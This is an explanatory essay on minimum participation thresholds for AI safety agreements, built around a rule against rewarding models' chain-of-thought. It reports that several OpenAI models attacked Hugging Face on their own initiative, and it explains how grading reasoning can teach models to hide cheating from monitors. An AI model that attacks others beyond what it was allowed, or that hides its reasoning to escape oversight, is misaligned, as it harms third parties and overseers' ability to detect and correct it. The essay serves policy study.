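# Minimum participation thresholds and non-signatory developers in AI safety agreements

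## What is a participation threshold, and what would it apply to in AI?

A participation threshold is the minimum membership that an agreement needs before its obligations bind anyone. Many treaties contain one, and companies can write one into a contract. In AI safety, it would suit practices that a developer is willing to adopt only if enough of its rivals do too.

One candidate is the practice of keeping a reasoning model's written reasoning out of the reward used to train it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The grader could score the written reasoning too, but under this practice it scores only the final answer and the model's actions.

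Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning during training is meant to make scheming harder. Scheming means that an AI model hides its real aims from its developers while it pursues them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that models which cheat in training or sabotage a task often say so in their reasoning, in words as plain as "Let's hack". If a grader marks the model down whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can raise its score just as much by no longer mentioning the cheating as by stopping it. Korbak and colleagues warn that, for this kind of reason, training directly on the reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't improve a model's aims, but it preserves one of the few ways to detect bad ones.

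Parts of the industry already favour the practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, recommends that developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", all else equal. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, and its guidelines include a flat rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The difference in wording matters for an agreement because other considerations can override a preference that holds "all else equal", so it is hard to say when a company has broken it. A flat rule is easier to break, even by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders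 had read the reasoning in some training runs for its recent models.

### What the practice costs

A costly safety practice is a way of training, testing or releasing models that lowers risk but takes money, slows the developer down or makes its models less capable. One example is never rewarding a model's reasoning during training. Korbak and colleagues write that companies might want to reward reasoning to make it shorter, keep its steps valid and its style consistent, prevent offensive content, and perhaps better supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. They do not say how much a developer would lose by not doing this.

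Some figures exist for a related practice, avoiding model designs that reason without writing anything down. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor*, describes one such design, the looped Transformer, which passes data through the same block of the network several times before producing any text. Kahn cites studies in which it matched standard models with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* reports an informal survey of technical safety researchers, who were asked how much more efficient models without readable reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence. The median answer was ten times, but the answers varied enormously. These are guesses about systems that did not yet exist, but the paper concludes that coordination would probably fail if the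 efficiency penalty exceeded perhaps three times.

Safety practices can also require more computing power or delay releases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power per answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its model releases.

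A developer that bears such costs alone may lose customers to rivals that do not. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes this as a coordination problem: everyone might be better off if all developers kept to readable designs, but each might abandon them for fear of the competition. The paper's argument is about architecture, but it also applies to the reward signal to the extent that training on the reasoning gives a commercial advantage. People voiced this fear publicly in September 2026, when reports appeared that OpenAI's Astra model used looped Transformers. Kahn quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who responded to the company's assurances by saying that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" (TNW,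 *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026).

### Joining, staying out and the moment an agreement binds

Suppose the developers try to solve the problem with an agreement. A signatory is a developer or state that has accepted it, and a non-signatory, or outsider, is one that has not. Entry into force is when the obligations begin to bind the signatories. If the threshold is five signatories, the first four may keep rewarding written reasoning until a fifth joins, when all five become bound.

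In AI, a participation threshold would most naturally apply to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* defines the frontier relative to the average capability of the most capable existing models. A company can therefore enter or leave the group without changing anything it does, because other companies' models change.

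Some of these companies release open-weight models. They publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify the model and the developer cannot recall it. Alaga and Schuett designed a scheme under which developers would pause work on dangerous models and restrict access to similar ones already in use. Developers cannot restrict access to a model that others have downloaded, so Alaga and Schuett concluded that participants should not publish the weights of frontier models at all. The rule on written reasoning has a similar gap. A signatory could follow the rule in all its own training runs and then publish a model that someone else trains further with a grader that reads the reasoning.

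People who say an AI agreement "only works if everyone is in" usually conflate three decisions that the drafters have to make separately.

Eligibility rules determine who may join. Drafters could open the agreement to any developer, only to companies from certain countries, or only to those that keep their model weights private. The list of participants can also grow. The British government added organisations to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) after first publishing them, and Chinese developers made their own commitments in December 2024.

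The participation threshold is the number of parties that must join an agreement before it binds any of them. Eligibility rules do not determine this number. A threshold of four can apply to an agreement open to fifty developers or to one open to only four.

A third choice, which members still face after the agreement enters into force, is how to treat developers that stay out. Members can ignore them or rely on public opinion to influence them. Alaga and Schuett expect that a developer that ignored a widely observed pause would face pressure to join it. Members can also impose restrictions, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did on trade with countries outside it. A low threshold makes this decision more urgent because more developers may still be outside when the obligations begin.

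### A count, a share or a list

A threshold can take three forms. With invented figures, the rule on written reasoning could take effect:

- by count, once any five frontier developers have signed;
- by share, once the signatories together own 80 per cent of the computing power that trains frontier models;
- by a list of named parties, once OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have all signed.

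A count of signatories is the easiest threshold to check, but it gives every signatory equal weight. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names the six companies that accepted a set of voluntary safety commitments in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. A count would give Nvidia, whose main business is chips, the same weight as OpenAI. A share corrects for size if the parties can agree on what to measure and trust the measurement. A named list prevents the agreement from starting without the developers that matter most, but it gives each of them a veto and goes out of date as companies rise and fall. Drafters can also combine these forms.

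A contract between two developers has the shortest possible list of required signatories, and it binds neither until both have signed. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes talks in September 2026 on a legally binding contract under which the two companies would test each other's commercial models.

Public statements about conditional restraint tend to be much looser. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a market-leading company which expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. This is a condition but not a threshold, because it doesn't specify whether two rivals would be enough, or whether the company could continue if one rival held out. Similarly, a contributor to the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, which also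 covers a ban on training against written reasoning, suggests starting with a joint statement from "all the labs", but someone would still have to decide which labs to include.

### Benefits that stay with the adopter and benefits that everyone shares

Part of the benefit of a safety practice is private, meaning that the developer that adopts it benefits whatever others do, because its own models are safer and easier to manage. Korbak and colleagues recount that readable reasoning has helped developers notice when a model has fallen for malicious instructions on a website and when a bug in a test has made the test go wrong. Such reasoning also helps after an accident. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct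 what had happened.

A practice that makes a catastrophe less likely benefits rival developers and the public as well as the developer that adopts it, and nobody can charge them for that benefit. If a model copies itself out of its developer's control or sabotages the work people give it, the damage may extend beyond the company that trained it. In the July incident, the company under attack was not the one that had built the models.

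A little algebra shows why the mix matters. Let there be *n* developers, and let the practice cost each adopter *c*. Each adoption brings the adopter a private benefit *p*, and brings every developer, the adopter included, a shared benefit *s*. A developer that adopts alone ends up with *p* + *s* − *c*. If all of them adopt, each ends up with *p* + *ns* − *c*. An agreement has something to add when

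*p* + *s* < *c* < *p* + *ns*,

that is, when the practice does not pay for one developer alone but does pay for all of them together.

With five developers, *c* = 10, *p* = 3 and *s* = 2, a lone adopter loses 5. If all five adopt, each gains 3. But a developer that stays out while the other four adopt gets 8 in shared benefit, more than the 3 it would get by joining. This is called free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. If the private benefit were 9, the incentive to free-ride would disappear, because every developer would gain 1 by adopting even if nobody else did.

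This calculation leaves out three things. First, part of the cost comes from losing customers to rivals that use less expensive reasoning. That loss disappears if every developer adopts the practice, but the cost of the extra computing power remains. So joint adoption is cheaper for each developer than adopting alone, although an outsider could still win customers from those who had joined. Second, the shared benefit may arrive unevenly. If one careless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, most of the benefit comes only when the last developer adopts the practice. Third, *p* + *ns* omits the benefit to the public. A practice could cost developers more than they would collectively gain and still be well worth having for everybody else, in which case the companies have no reason of their own to agree on it. Delaney and colleagues therefore base the choice between company agreements,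 domestic policy and international agreements on how the cost to the developer compares with the benefit to society.

For written reasoning, neither benefit is certain to last. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and fourteen co-authors (2026) looked at two rough indicators, how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes raised the first, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise the second. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Keeping graders away from the reasoning would address only one of several causes of that decline. Korbak and colleagues want to preserve readable reasoning, but they object to binding promises about it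 because some forms of training on the reasoning might make models substantially safer, and a firm commitment would rule them out. This is a good argument for letting members revise the rule, but a weaker one for having no rule.

### Companies and states

An agreement among companies and an agreement among states can contain the same obligation, but different parties can enforce it. Alaga and Schuett start with purely voluntary schemes, which rely only on goodwill. Companies can go further and make their commitments legally binding, so that a company that breaks them is liable under the contract. Governments can require the practice by law and fine violators. In early 2026 most of the field still relied on voluntary commitments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn risk-management practices into legal requirements.

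Companies that agree among themselves to hold back also have to worry about competition law, and the Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about it already discourages cooperation on safety. States do not face that obstacle, and a state can compel the developers on its territory to comply, including those that never wanted to sign. No comparable authority can compel states, so an agreement among them depends largely on its members finding it worth keeping.

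The number of acceptances also depends on whether the parties are developers or states. All six signatories of the White House Accord are American companies, so they would count as six acceptances in an agreement among developers but as one, by the United States, in a treaty.

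## Why would a threshold bring in developers who would otherwise stay out?

A participation threshold gives a developer a reason to sign because its refusal can prevent the agreement from starting, which would leave it no restraint by others to benefit from. Without a threshold, it could stay out and free-ride on the developers that joined. Economists developed this argument in the 1990s to explain environmental treaties, because countries that share a polluted atmosphere face much the same choice.

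An example with ten developers of equal size illustrates most of the theory. Each is considering a costly safety practice, such as not showing graders a model's written reasoning. Adopting it costs the adopter 3.5 and gives every developer, including the adopter, a benefit of 1. If *k* developers adopt, each adopter has a net benefit of *k* − 3.5 and each non-adopter has a net benefit of *k*.

As in the earlier example with five developers, each developer does better by refusing, whatever the others do. Here, a developer that refuses saves 3.5 and gives up 1, so it gains 2.5. All ten therefore refuse and get 0, although each would get 6.5 if all ten adopted.

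### Without a threshold, the agreement stays small

When no authority can compel developers to join an agreement or stay in it, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists call these conditions internal and external stability. Barrett (1994) studied treaties between countries that face the same constraint and concluded that they achieve little more than no cooperation would when many countries share a resource.

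Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses payoffs of the same form as those above, with countries first choosing whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to cooperate, and the outsiders decide separately. In the ten-developer example, the outsiders never adopt. The signatories adopt only if they gain as a group, which requires *k* − 3.5 to be above zero, so they need at least four members.

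A group of four meets both conditions. Each member gets 0.5. If one leaves, the other three would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they stop and the leaver gets 0. An outsider gets 4 but would get only 1.5 as the fifth member, so it stays out. A group of five is unstable because a member that leaves goes from 1.5 to 4 while the remaining four continue. Every larger group is unstable for the same reason.

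Four developers therefore adopt the practice and six free-ride. Together the ten get 26 out of a possible 65. Each further adopter would add 6.5 to the total but lose 2.5 itself.

Barrett concludes that the stable group is large only when cooperation is barely worthwhile, because it is the smallest group that finds cooperation worthwhile. If the practice cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, all ten developers would sign, because nine could not profitably continue without the tenth, but each would gain only 0.5. When the gains are large, a few developers can profit from the practice by themselves, and the rest leave it to them.

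The size of the group depends on the assumptions. A paper published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, applies Barrett's approach to countries that choose how much pollution to cut, rather than whether to cut it. With ten identical countries, the stable group has three members. This group raises the countries' combined benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. Other formulas for costs and benefits produce stable groups ranging from no countries to all of them. But when there are many countries, the stable group is large only if cooperation adds very little.

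### How a threshold makes a signature decisive

Suppose the ten developers add a clause that sets a threshold of ten. Each developer is now pivotal, meaning that its refusal alone keeps the agreement from entering into force. If nine have signed, the tenth gets 6.5 by signing and 0 by refusing. Without the threshold, it could have refused and still gained 9 from the others' restraint. *Flexible Integration* explains that a minimum participation rule forces everyone to take part when free-riding is most tempting, which is when most of the others have already joined.

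With a threshold of ten, signing early is also safe, because the agreement binds no one until the tenth developer signs. If only three others sign, a developer gets 0 whether it signs or refuses. Signing therefore never leaves a developer worse off than refusing, and it leaves the developer 6.5 better off if the other nine sign.

Even so, "nobody signs" remains an equilibrium, because no developer can gain by changing its decision alone. If none of the other nine has signed, or only two or five have, one more signature achieves nothing, so a developer has no reason to offer it. Barrett avoids this outcome by assuming that a country joins whenever joining leaves it no worse off. Real developers may need more encouragement, because signing takes legal work and management attention. Even a little of either makes refusal the better choice for a developer that expects the agreement to fail. Conversely,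 a small reward for signing, such as good publicity, makes signing the better choice whatever the others do.

In the models, each developer decides only once whether to join. In practice, a developer could sign, wait for the obligations to begin and then withdraw. To prevent this, the drafters would have to make the obligations lapse whenever membership fell below the threshold, as well as delaying them until membership reached it.

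### Seven members and a contest to stay outside

A lower threshold can leave some developers with no reason to join. If the agreement needs seven signatures and gets exactly seven, each member gets 3.5 and each of the three outsiders gets 7. A member that left would get 0 because the agreement would lapse, and an outsider that joined as the eighth member would get 4.5 instead of 7.

| Developers that adopt | Each adopter gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
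|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

Every developer would rather be one of the three outsiders, and the theory doesn't determine which of the 120 possible groups of seven will form. Barrett likens this to the game of chicken, in which each player hopes the other will give way. He adds that if countries choose one after another, the first to decide stay out and the last have to join. With a threshold of seven, the first three developers would refuse and the other seven would sign. Each developer therefore has a reason to announce early that it will never join, but if four of them do this and mean it, the agreement fails.

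Developers also have to guess how many others will sign. *Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz, 2006) studies countries that know how much they would give up by joining but not how much the others would. Each compares the gain from joining if its signature is needed with the loss if it isn't. With a threshold of seven, a developer gains 3.5 by signing if exactly six others sign, and loses 2.5 if seven or more others do. It should sign if it considers the first case at least five-sevenths as likely as the second.

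A high threshold secures more restraint if the agreement enters into force, but it also makes failure more likely. Kohnz finds that if even the most reluctant countries prefer universal restraint to none, the best threshold is unanimity. If some countries would lose even from universal restraint, they will never sign, so a unanimous threshold cannot be met. The best threshold is then the lowest one that still gives the willing countries a reason to join. In this second case, having countries decide in turn rather than at the same time reduces the expected benefit, because early decisions reveal information that leads some willing countries to hold back. A company agreement could avoid this by collecting every developer's answer on the same day.

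Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, had already examined minimum participation in a treaty on greenhouse gases. They found that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects, whereas Barrett was pessimistic about large numbers. The difference comes at least partly from the threshold. They also found that the best threshold changes little with circumstances. According to Kohnz, the best threshold in their simulations, as a share of all countries, hardly moved with the number of countries or the cost of acting, but it did depend on how the benefits were distributed. Nobody has reliable figures for how the benefits of AI safety practices are distributed among developers, so drafters can't simply take a percentage from this work.

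### Who would vote for a threshold?

The discussion so far has taken the threshold as given. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003), the countries set it themselves in a three-stage game. They first choose the minimum membership, then each decides whether to sign, and finally all of them decide how to act.

The developers can solve such a game by working backwards. In the last stage, signatories adopt the practice if the agreement is in force, and outsiders don't. In the second stage, exactly as many developers sign as the threshold requires, provided that the threshold is at least four and they avoid the outcome in which nobody signs. So when developers vote for a threshold in the first stage, they are choosing among the outcomes listed in the table above.

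A developer that doesn't know whether it would end up inside or outside would choose a threshold of ten, which guarantees it 6.5. A threshold of seven would give it only 4.55 on average. A developer that is confident of staying outside would prefer a threshold of seven, eight or nine, each of which gives it more than 6.5. It would also much prefer a threshold of seven to no threshold, because it gets 7 when seven developers join and only 4 when the four who would join without a threshold do. This helps explain the main result that Carraro and colleagues report, in which the threshold holds a partial group together and all countries can agree to the rule even when some of them don't intend to sign.

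Support for a high threshold is therefore weak evidence that a developer intends to join. A developer may vote for a threshold of nine out of ten because it expects to be the one that stays out.

Real treaties don't quite match these models. *Flexible Integration* cites a list of 297 environmental treaties that Barrett published in 2003, of which only nine had no minimum. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than they require. If thresholds alone prevented free-riding, membership should stop at the minimum, because each further member would lose by joining. He suggests that the threshold usually serves as a "coordination device" that reassures countries that are happy to join as long as enough others do, but has little effect on those that would rather free-ride.

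Some company agreements may work this way too. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2009) models competing firms that can sign an agreement with a regulator to cut pollution, and that may escape stricter rules if they do. No agreement forms if outsiders benefit from it as much as signatories. If signatories keep part of the benefit, an agreement can form, but only with a minimum participation rule, and then every firm signs. Either every firm signs or none does because the advantage of being a signatory grows with the number of signatories.

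A small change to the ten-developer example has a similar effect. Suppose signatories share their safety test results, and each signatory gains an extra 0.3 for every developer in the agreement, itself included. The eighth developer to join would still lose 0.1, but the ninth would gain 0.2 and the tenth would gain 0.5. A threshold of nine now brings in all ten, and none of them then wants to leave. Drafters can therefore make a threshold more effective by giving signatories something that outsiders do not get.

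Brau and Carraro advise against rules that close the agreement to newcomers, because signatories may have an incentive to limit the number of members. They also find that a mandatory minimum effort can raise firms' profits by pushing their output towards the level a cartel would choose. Customers may pay for part of that gain, which is one reason competition authorities would look closely at such an agreement among AI developers.

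### Would the other nine really give up?

A threshold of ten works only through the threat to abandon the agreement if anyone refuses. If nine developers sign and the tenth holds out, the clause means that nobody is bound and everyone gets 0. But the nine could delete the clause and go ahead, and each would get 5.5. The holdout would then get 9, compared with 6.5 if it had signed. A developer that foresees this will refuse, and each of the other nine can reason in the same way.

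Barrett considers such threats empty. He argues that negotiators can always meet again, so they can't commit not to renegotiate, and nobody should believe a threat that would hurt everyone who carried it out. In his model, the threat to let an agreement lapse is believable only if the remaining members would do no better by continuing without the one that left. With these payoffs, that is true of an agreement among four developers but not among five or more.

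Repeated dealings do not raise this limit. Barrett examines a strategy called "Getting-Even", under which members punish a defector by abandoning the practice until the defector has made amends by adopting it alone. With ten developers, each of the nine punishers would get 1 during the punishment, when only the defector adopts the practice, but 6.5 if they forgave the defector at once, so they would forgive. With four developers, each punisher would get 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving, so the threat of punishment is believable.

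However, this objection assumes that the nine could stay together after the tenth refused. Each of them would be tempted to leave for the same reason, and to prevent that they would need a credible threshold of nine just after failing to enforce one of ten. Kohnz uses a version of this argument to defend unanimous thresholds, pointing out that the groups that can survive without a threshold are very small. If a refusal eventually reduced the agreement to four members, the refuser would get 4 instead of 6.5 and would regret refusing.

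If one developer left an agreement, the number that followed would depend on how far ahead the developers look. Biancardi and Di Liddo (2008) contrast two traditions in game theory. One assumes that the whole group breaks up when a member leaves, and the other assumes that the rest stay. In an intermediate approach, called farsightedness, each member considers who else would leave after it, until the group reaches a stable size.

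By this reasoning, a group of four of the ten developers holds, as before. Members of a group of five, six or seven would leave, since each gets at most 3.5 inside and would get 4 as an outsider once only four members remained. Members of a group of eight get 4.5. If one left, others would follow until four remained, and it would end up with 4, so all eight stay. Groups of nine and ten shrink to eight, because a member that leaves can expect 8 as an outsider. Farsighted developers would therefore not carry out the threat behind a threshold of ten, but they could sustain a group of eight, which brings the ten developers a total of 52 out of a possible 65. Kohnz's defence overstates what a threshold of ten can achieve in this example, but Barrett's limit of four is too low if developers think several moves ahead.

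The threat can also work without being certain. A holdout gets 9 if the others go ahead and 0 if they give up, so it gains on average by staying out only if it thinks they are more than 72 per cent likely to go ahead. Anything that makes renewed cooperation doubtful or slow therefore helps hold the agreement together.

A legally binding contract is one way to do this. Barrett limits his theory to states partly because companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce, provided that cooperation between them is legal. A court could hold a signatory to a promise not to join any smaller substitute agreement. But parties to a contract can usually release one another from it, and the nine would all want to. The promise would be stronger if someone with different interests, such as a regulator that preferred ten members to nine, also had to consent to any change.

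Renegotiation also takes time. Suppose the practice would be useful for two years. If the nine needed more than about seven months to agree on new terms, the holdout would get less than 6.5 even if the nine eventually went ahead, because it would have lost the benefit of their restraint in the meantime. Drafters could lengthen the delay by requiring a waiting period before signatories may lower the threshold. But if the practice is urgent, a longer delay is a drawback because it leaves everyone unprotected.

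Reputation is the least certain of the three remedies. If the same developers expect to negotiate many agreements, the nine may prefer to let the first one fail so that others take the next threshold seriously. Barrett's analysis of repeated dealings gives this little support, because the group would still gain by forgiving each time. But he assumes that all players know one another's payoffs. If developers are unsure how stubborn their rivals are, a record of walking away could make the threat to do it again more believable.

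All these remedies are meant to make the same threat more believable. Signatories could instead penalise outsiders directly. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring countries from free-riding on the Montreal Protocol.

### A model of an AI race with conditional promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) concerns AI, unlike the work above. It models a race between developers in which a promise to work safely takes effect only if both sides make it, which is a participation threshold of two out of two.

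In each round of the race, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs something, while unsafe work is free and, in most of the simulations, one and a half times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize far larger than the income earned along the way, and developers that finish together share it. A winner that has worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

At this speed, if the probability of disaster is below about 33 per cent, the two developers are better off on average when both take the risk. If it is above about 78 per cent, they work safely even without an agreement. Between those figures, an agreement could help, because both would be better off working safely but competition drives them to take risks.

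Han and colleagues let developers adopt any of five strategies:

- promise to work safely and do so if the other side also promises, but never punish a cheat;
- promise, keep the promise on the same condition, and punish a rival that breaks its own;
- promise and then cheat;
- refuse to promise and work unsafely;
- refuse to promise but work safely anyway.

Developers that follow the first two strategies work unsafely when the other developer refuses to promise. Punishment slows down a developer that breaks its promise in later rounds. If the other developer imposes the punishment, it slows down too, though perhaps by less. In a second version, an outside institution punishes developers that break their promises, without slowing down the other developer. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refused to promise.

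In the simulations, a population of 100 developers meet in pairs and tend to copy those that do well, rather than calculate the best strategy. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then measure how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

When the risk of disaster is low, most developers refuse to promise and work unsafely. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the strategy of promising, keeping the promise and punishing cheats spreads. At higher risks, most developers work safely without promising anything. Compared with a rule that punishes all unsafe work, conditional promises lead to less unsafe work in much of the middle range, especially where punishment is weak or would greatly set back the punisher. They also leave developers free to take risks when the danger is low. Results are similar when an institution does the punishing,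 but where punishment is inefficient, some developers continue to promise and cheat.

In the middle range, a developer that refuses to promise gets no head start, because its rival then works unsafely too. A pivotal developer signs for the same reason. If the rival had promised unconditionally to be safe, the developer that refused would have overtaken it and taken the prize.

This is encouraging, but the problem is easier in the model than it is for frontier developers. The model has only two competitors, so neither can stay outside and benefit from an agreement among the others, which is the difficulty in the ten-developer example. In Barrett's models, two parties can always sustain full cooperation, but even three may not be able to. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative conclusions for larger races, but they leave commitments among more than two developers to future work.

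In the model, each side can also tell whether the other kept its promise and can slow it down if it did not. Both are hard for a developer that never sees its rival's training runs. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation could serve as the punishment, but someone would still have to discover the cheating.

The model's most consequential assumption is that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so a one-in-four chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If a scheming AI system caused damage far beyond the company that trained it, developers ought to work safely even when the risk is much lower. But their own incentives would not change, so at those lower risks they would still prefer to race, whether or not they could make a conditional promise.

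## Have thresholds worked in experiments and in treaties?

In laboratory experiments, groups usually choose a threshold and meet it when an agreement needs everyone, but they often fail when a few members would be enough. Evidence from treaties is harder to interpret because governments set the thresholds themselves and often know roughly who intends to join.

### Six players who all had to join

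*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) tested the theory on 72 people in groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, the group first voted on how many members an agreement needed to take effect, and the number with the most votes became the threshold. Each player then decided whether to join. Players could see one another's votes and how many of the others had already joined or refused, so they knew when the agreement depended on them.

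Each player started a round with 10 units and kept them if no agreement took effect. If one did, each member contributed all 10 units, and each contribution gave every one of the six players 4.5 units, whether or not they had joined. If all six joined, each finished with 27. In half of the groups, three players received 5 units per contribution and the other three received 4, but this made no significant difference.

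Theory predicts that the players will vote to require six members and then all join. The groups chose six in 86 of 120 rounds, and everyone joined in 82 of those. An agreement of some size formed in 85 per cent of rounds.

On average, the groups earned 87.5 per cent of the highest possible total. McEvoy and colleagues compare this with three earlier experiments that set no minimum, where the averages were 60.5 per cent, 57.9 per cent and, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 22 per cent. These experiments are poor controls because their payoffs were different. In the six-player game, a group that never cooperated would still earn 37 per cent of the maximum. The groups captured about 80 per cent of the gain that cooperation offered, which is a more informative measure. Since nobody played the same game without a threshold, it is unclear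 how much of that gain the threshold produced. The 120 rounds also came from only six groups.

### Profitable agreements that players blocked

In the other six groups, only the first three contributions produced any benefit, so the total payoff was highest if three players joined and three free-rode. Each member would then get 13.5 and each outsider 23.5, compared with 10 each without an agreement.

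These groups chose a requirement of three in only 59 of 120 rounds, and the agreement then failed in 31 of those 59. In another 31 rounds they chose a requirement of six, although the last three contributions would be wasted. If all six joined, each got 13.5, the same as a member of a group of three would get, so the stricter requirement only prevented others from getting more than members did.

In most of the failures, a player whose refusal would end the agreement deliberately refused, giving up 3.5 units. In 18 of the 31 failures, that player had voted for a requirement of three in the same round.

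McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of inequality. In their model, players weigh the gain from joining against how far they would be behind the others. A member of a group of three is 10 units behind each of the three players outside it, an average gap of 6 units across the five other players. The gain from joining is 3.5 units. A player will therefore refuse to join if they mind each unit of that average gap more than about 0.58 times as much as a unit of their own money. The same player may still vote for a requirement of three, hoping that three others will join.

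Players could also have been refusing to join as a bargaining tactic, because in a group that stays together for 20 rounds, refusing now may persuade the others to join next time. When the same economists later changed the groups between rounds, which removes most of this motive, players still often blocked profitable agreements. Thresholds remained highly effective when they required everyone to join.

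McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, varied how much better outsiders did than members while holding the number of members needed constant. Agreements formed less often as this difference grew. This suggests that a larger advantage for free-riders makes willing members less likely to go ahead with a partial agreement, even when those members would still profit.

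### Lower thresholds were not easier to meet

Drafters might expect a lower threshold to produce more agreements, even if each covers fewer members. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested this with groups of four. If all four joined, each finished with 1.6 times their starting money. If three joined and the fourth contributed nothing, the members finished with 1.2 times their starting money and the outsider with 2.2 times.

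In some groups, an agreement needed all four members, and in others it needed at least three. A third set of groups tried for four first and, if that failed, could try again with three. The lower requirement did not increase the number of agreements. Total payoffs were highest in the groups that started with a requirement of four, whether or not they could try again with three.

The fallback bears on Barrett's objection that a threat to abandon an agreement isn't credible when most members would rather save it. The players knew in advance that the group would get a second chance with three members, so each had a reason to refuse in the first stage. The groups still did well, but the experimenters offered only one second chance and fixed its terms, while real negotiators could argue about the number of chances and the terms.

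Gerber and colleagues also found that many groups accepted an agreement in which three players joined and one free-rode. They consider this evidence against a widespread strong dislike of inequality. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the refusals that McEvoy and colleagues observed, but the number of free-riders may partly explain the difference. Members had to tolerate one free-rider in the four-player game and three in the six-player game.

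High thresholds have sometimes done worse. McEvoy and Stranlund cite two experiments from the 1980s in which groups of seven could secure a shared benefit if enough members gave up five dollars. Groups succeeded less often when they needed five contributors than when they needed three. Promising to return the money if the group fell short had no significant effect on contributions. This is a difficulty for the theory, because a participation threshold gives the same protection to a developer that signs early. However, extra contributions were wasted in these games, so people had a reason to hold back once they expected enough others to pay.

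### From laboratory players to AI developers

Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were special, with identical players, small groups and perfect enforcement, but they expect the basic findings to hold in more complex settings. For AI, the small groups are more realistic than the other two conditions, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

If players are identical and an agreement needs three members out of six, it doesn't matter which three join. Among AI developers it could matter a great deal, because three small companies might leave most of the risk untouched. Even the experiment with unequal payoffs gave every player the same contribution and cost. No player was so important that the agreement would be pointless without them, but a large AI developer would negotiate from that position.

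Enforcement was automatic too. Once an agreement took effect, its members had to contribute, so participants only had to decide whether to join. Developers would also have to decide whether to trust one another to comply.

Free-riders in the laboratory earned more than members but took nothing from them. An AI developer outside an agreement could take customers from signatories and spend the revenue on its next model. A company might therefore block a partial agreement for commercial reasons, even if it didn't care about fairness. Agreements that tolerate outsiders would then be harder to form than they were in the laboratory.

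### Why ratification figures can mislead

Treaties involve unequal parties and large stakes. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that minimum participation rules help treaties gain ratifications. A state ratifies a treaty it has signed when it confirms, usually under its own domestic procedures, that it accepts the treaty. The study starts from the premise that governments are often unsure whether others will cooperate.

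Negotiators choose the threshold, and any study of its effect has to account for that. They may set a high one because they expect free-riding, in which case treaties with high thresholds will have fewer ratifications even if the thresholds help. They may also set a number they know they can reach, which would make the threshold look more effective than it is. In *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014), a student paper on 74 multilateral treaties, only one of the 21 human rights treaties required ratification by particular states or kinds of state, so comparing that group with environmental or security treaties would mix the effect of the threshold with the effect of the subject.

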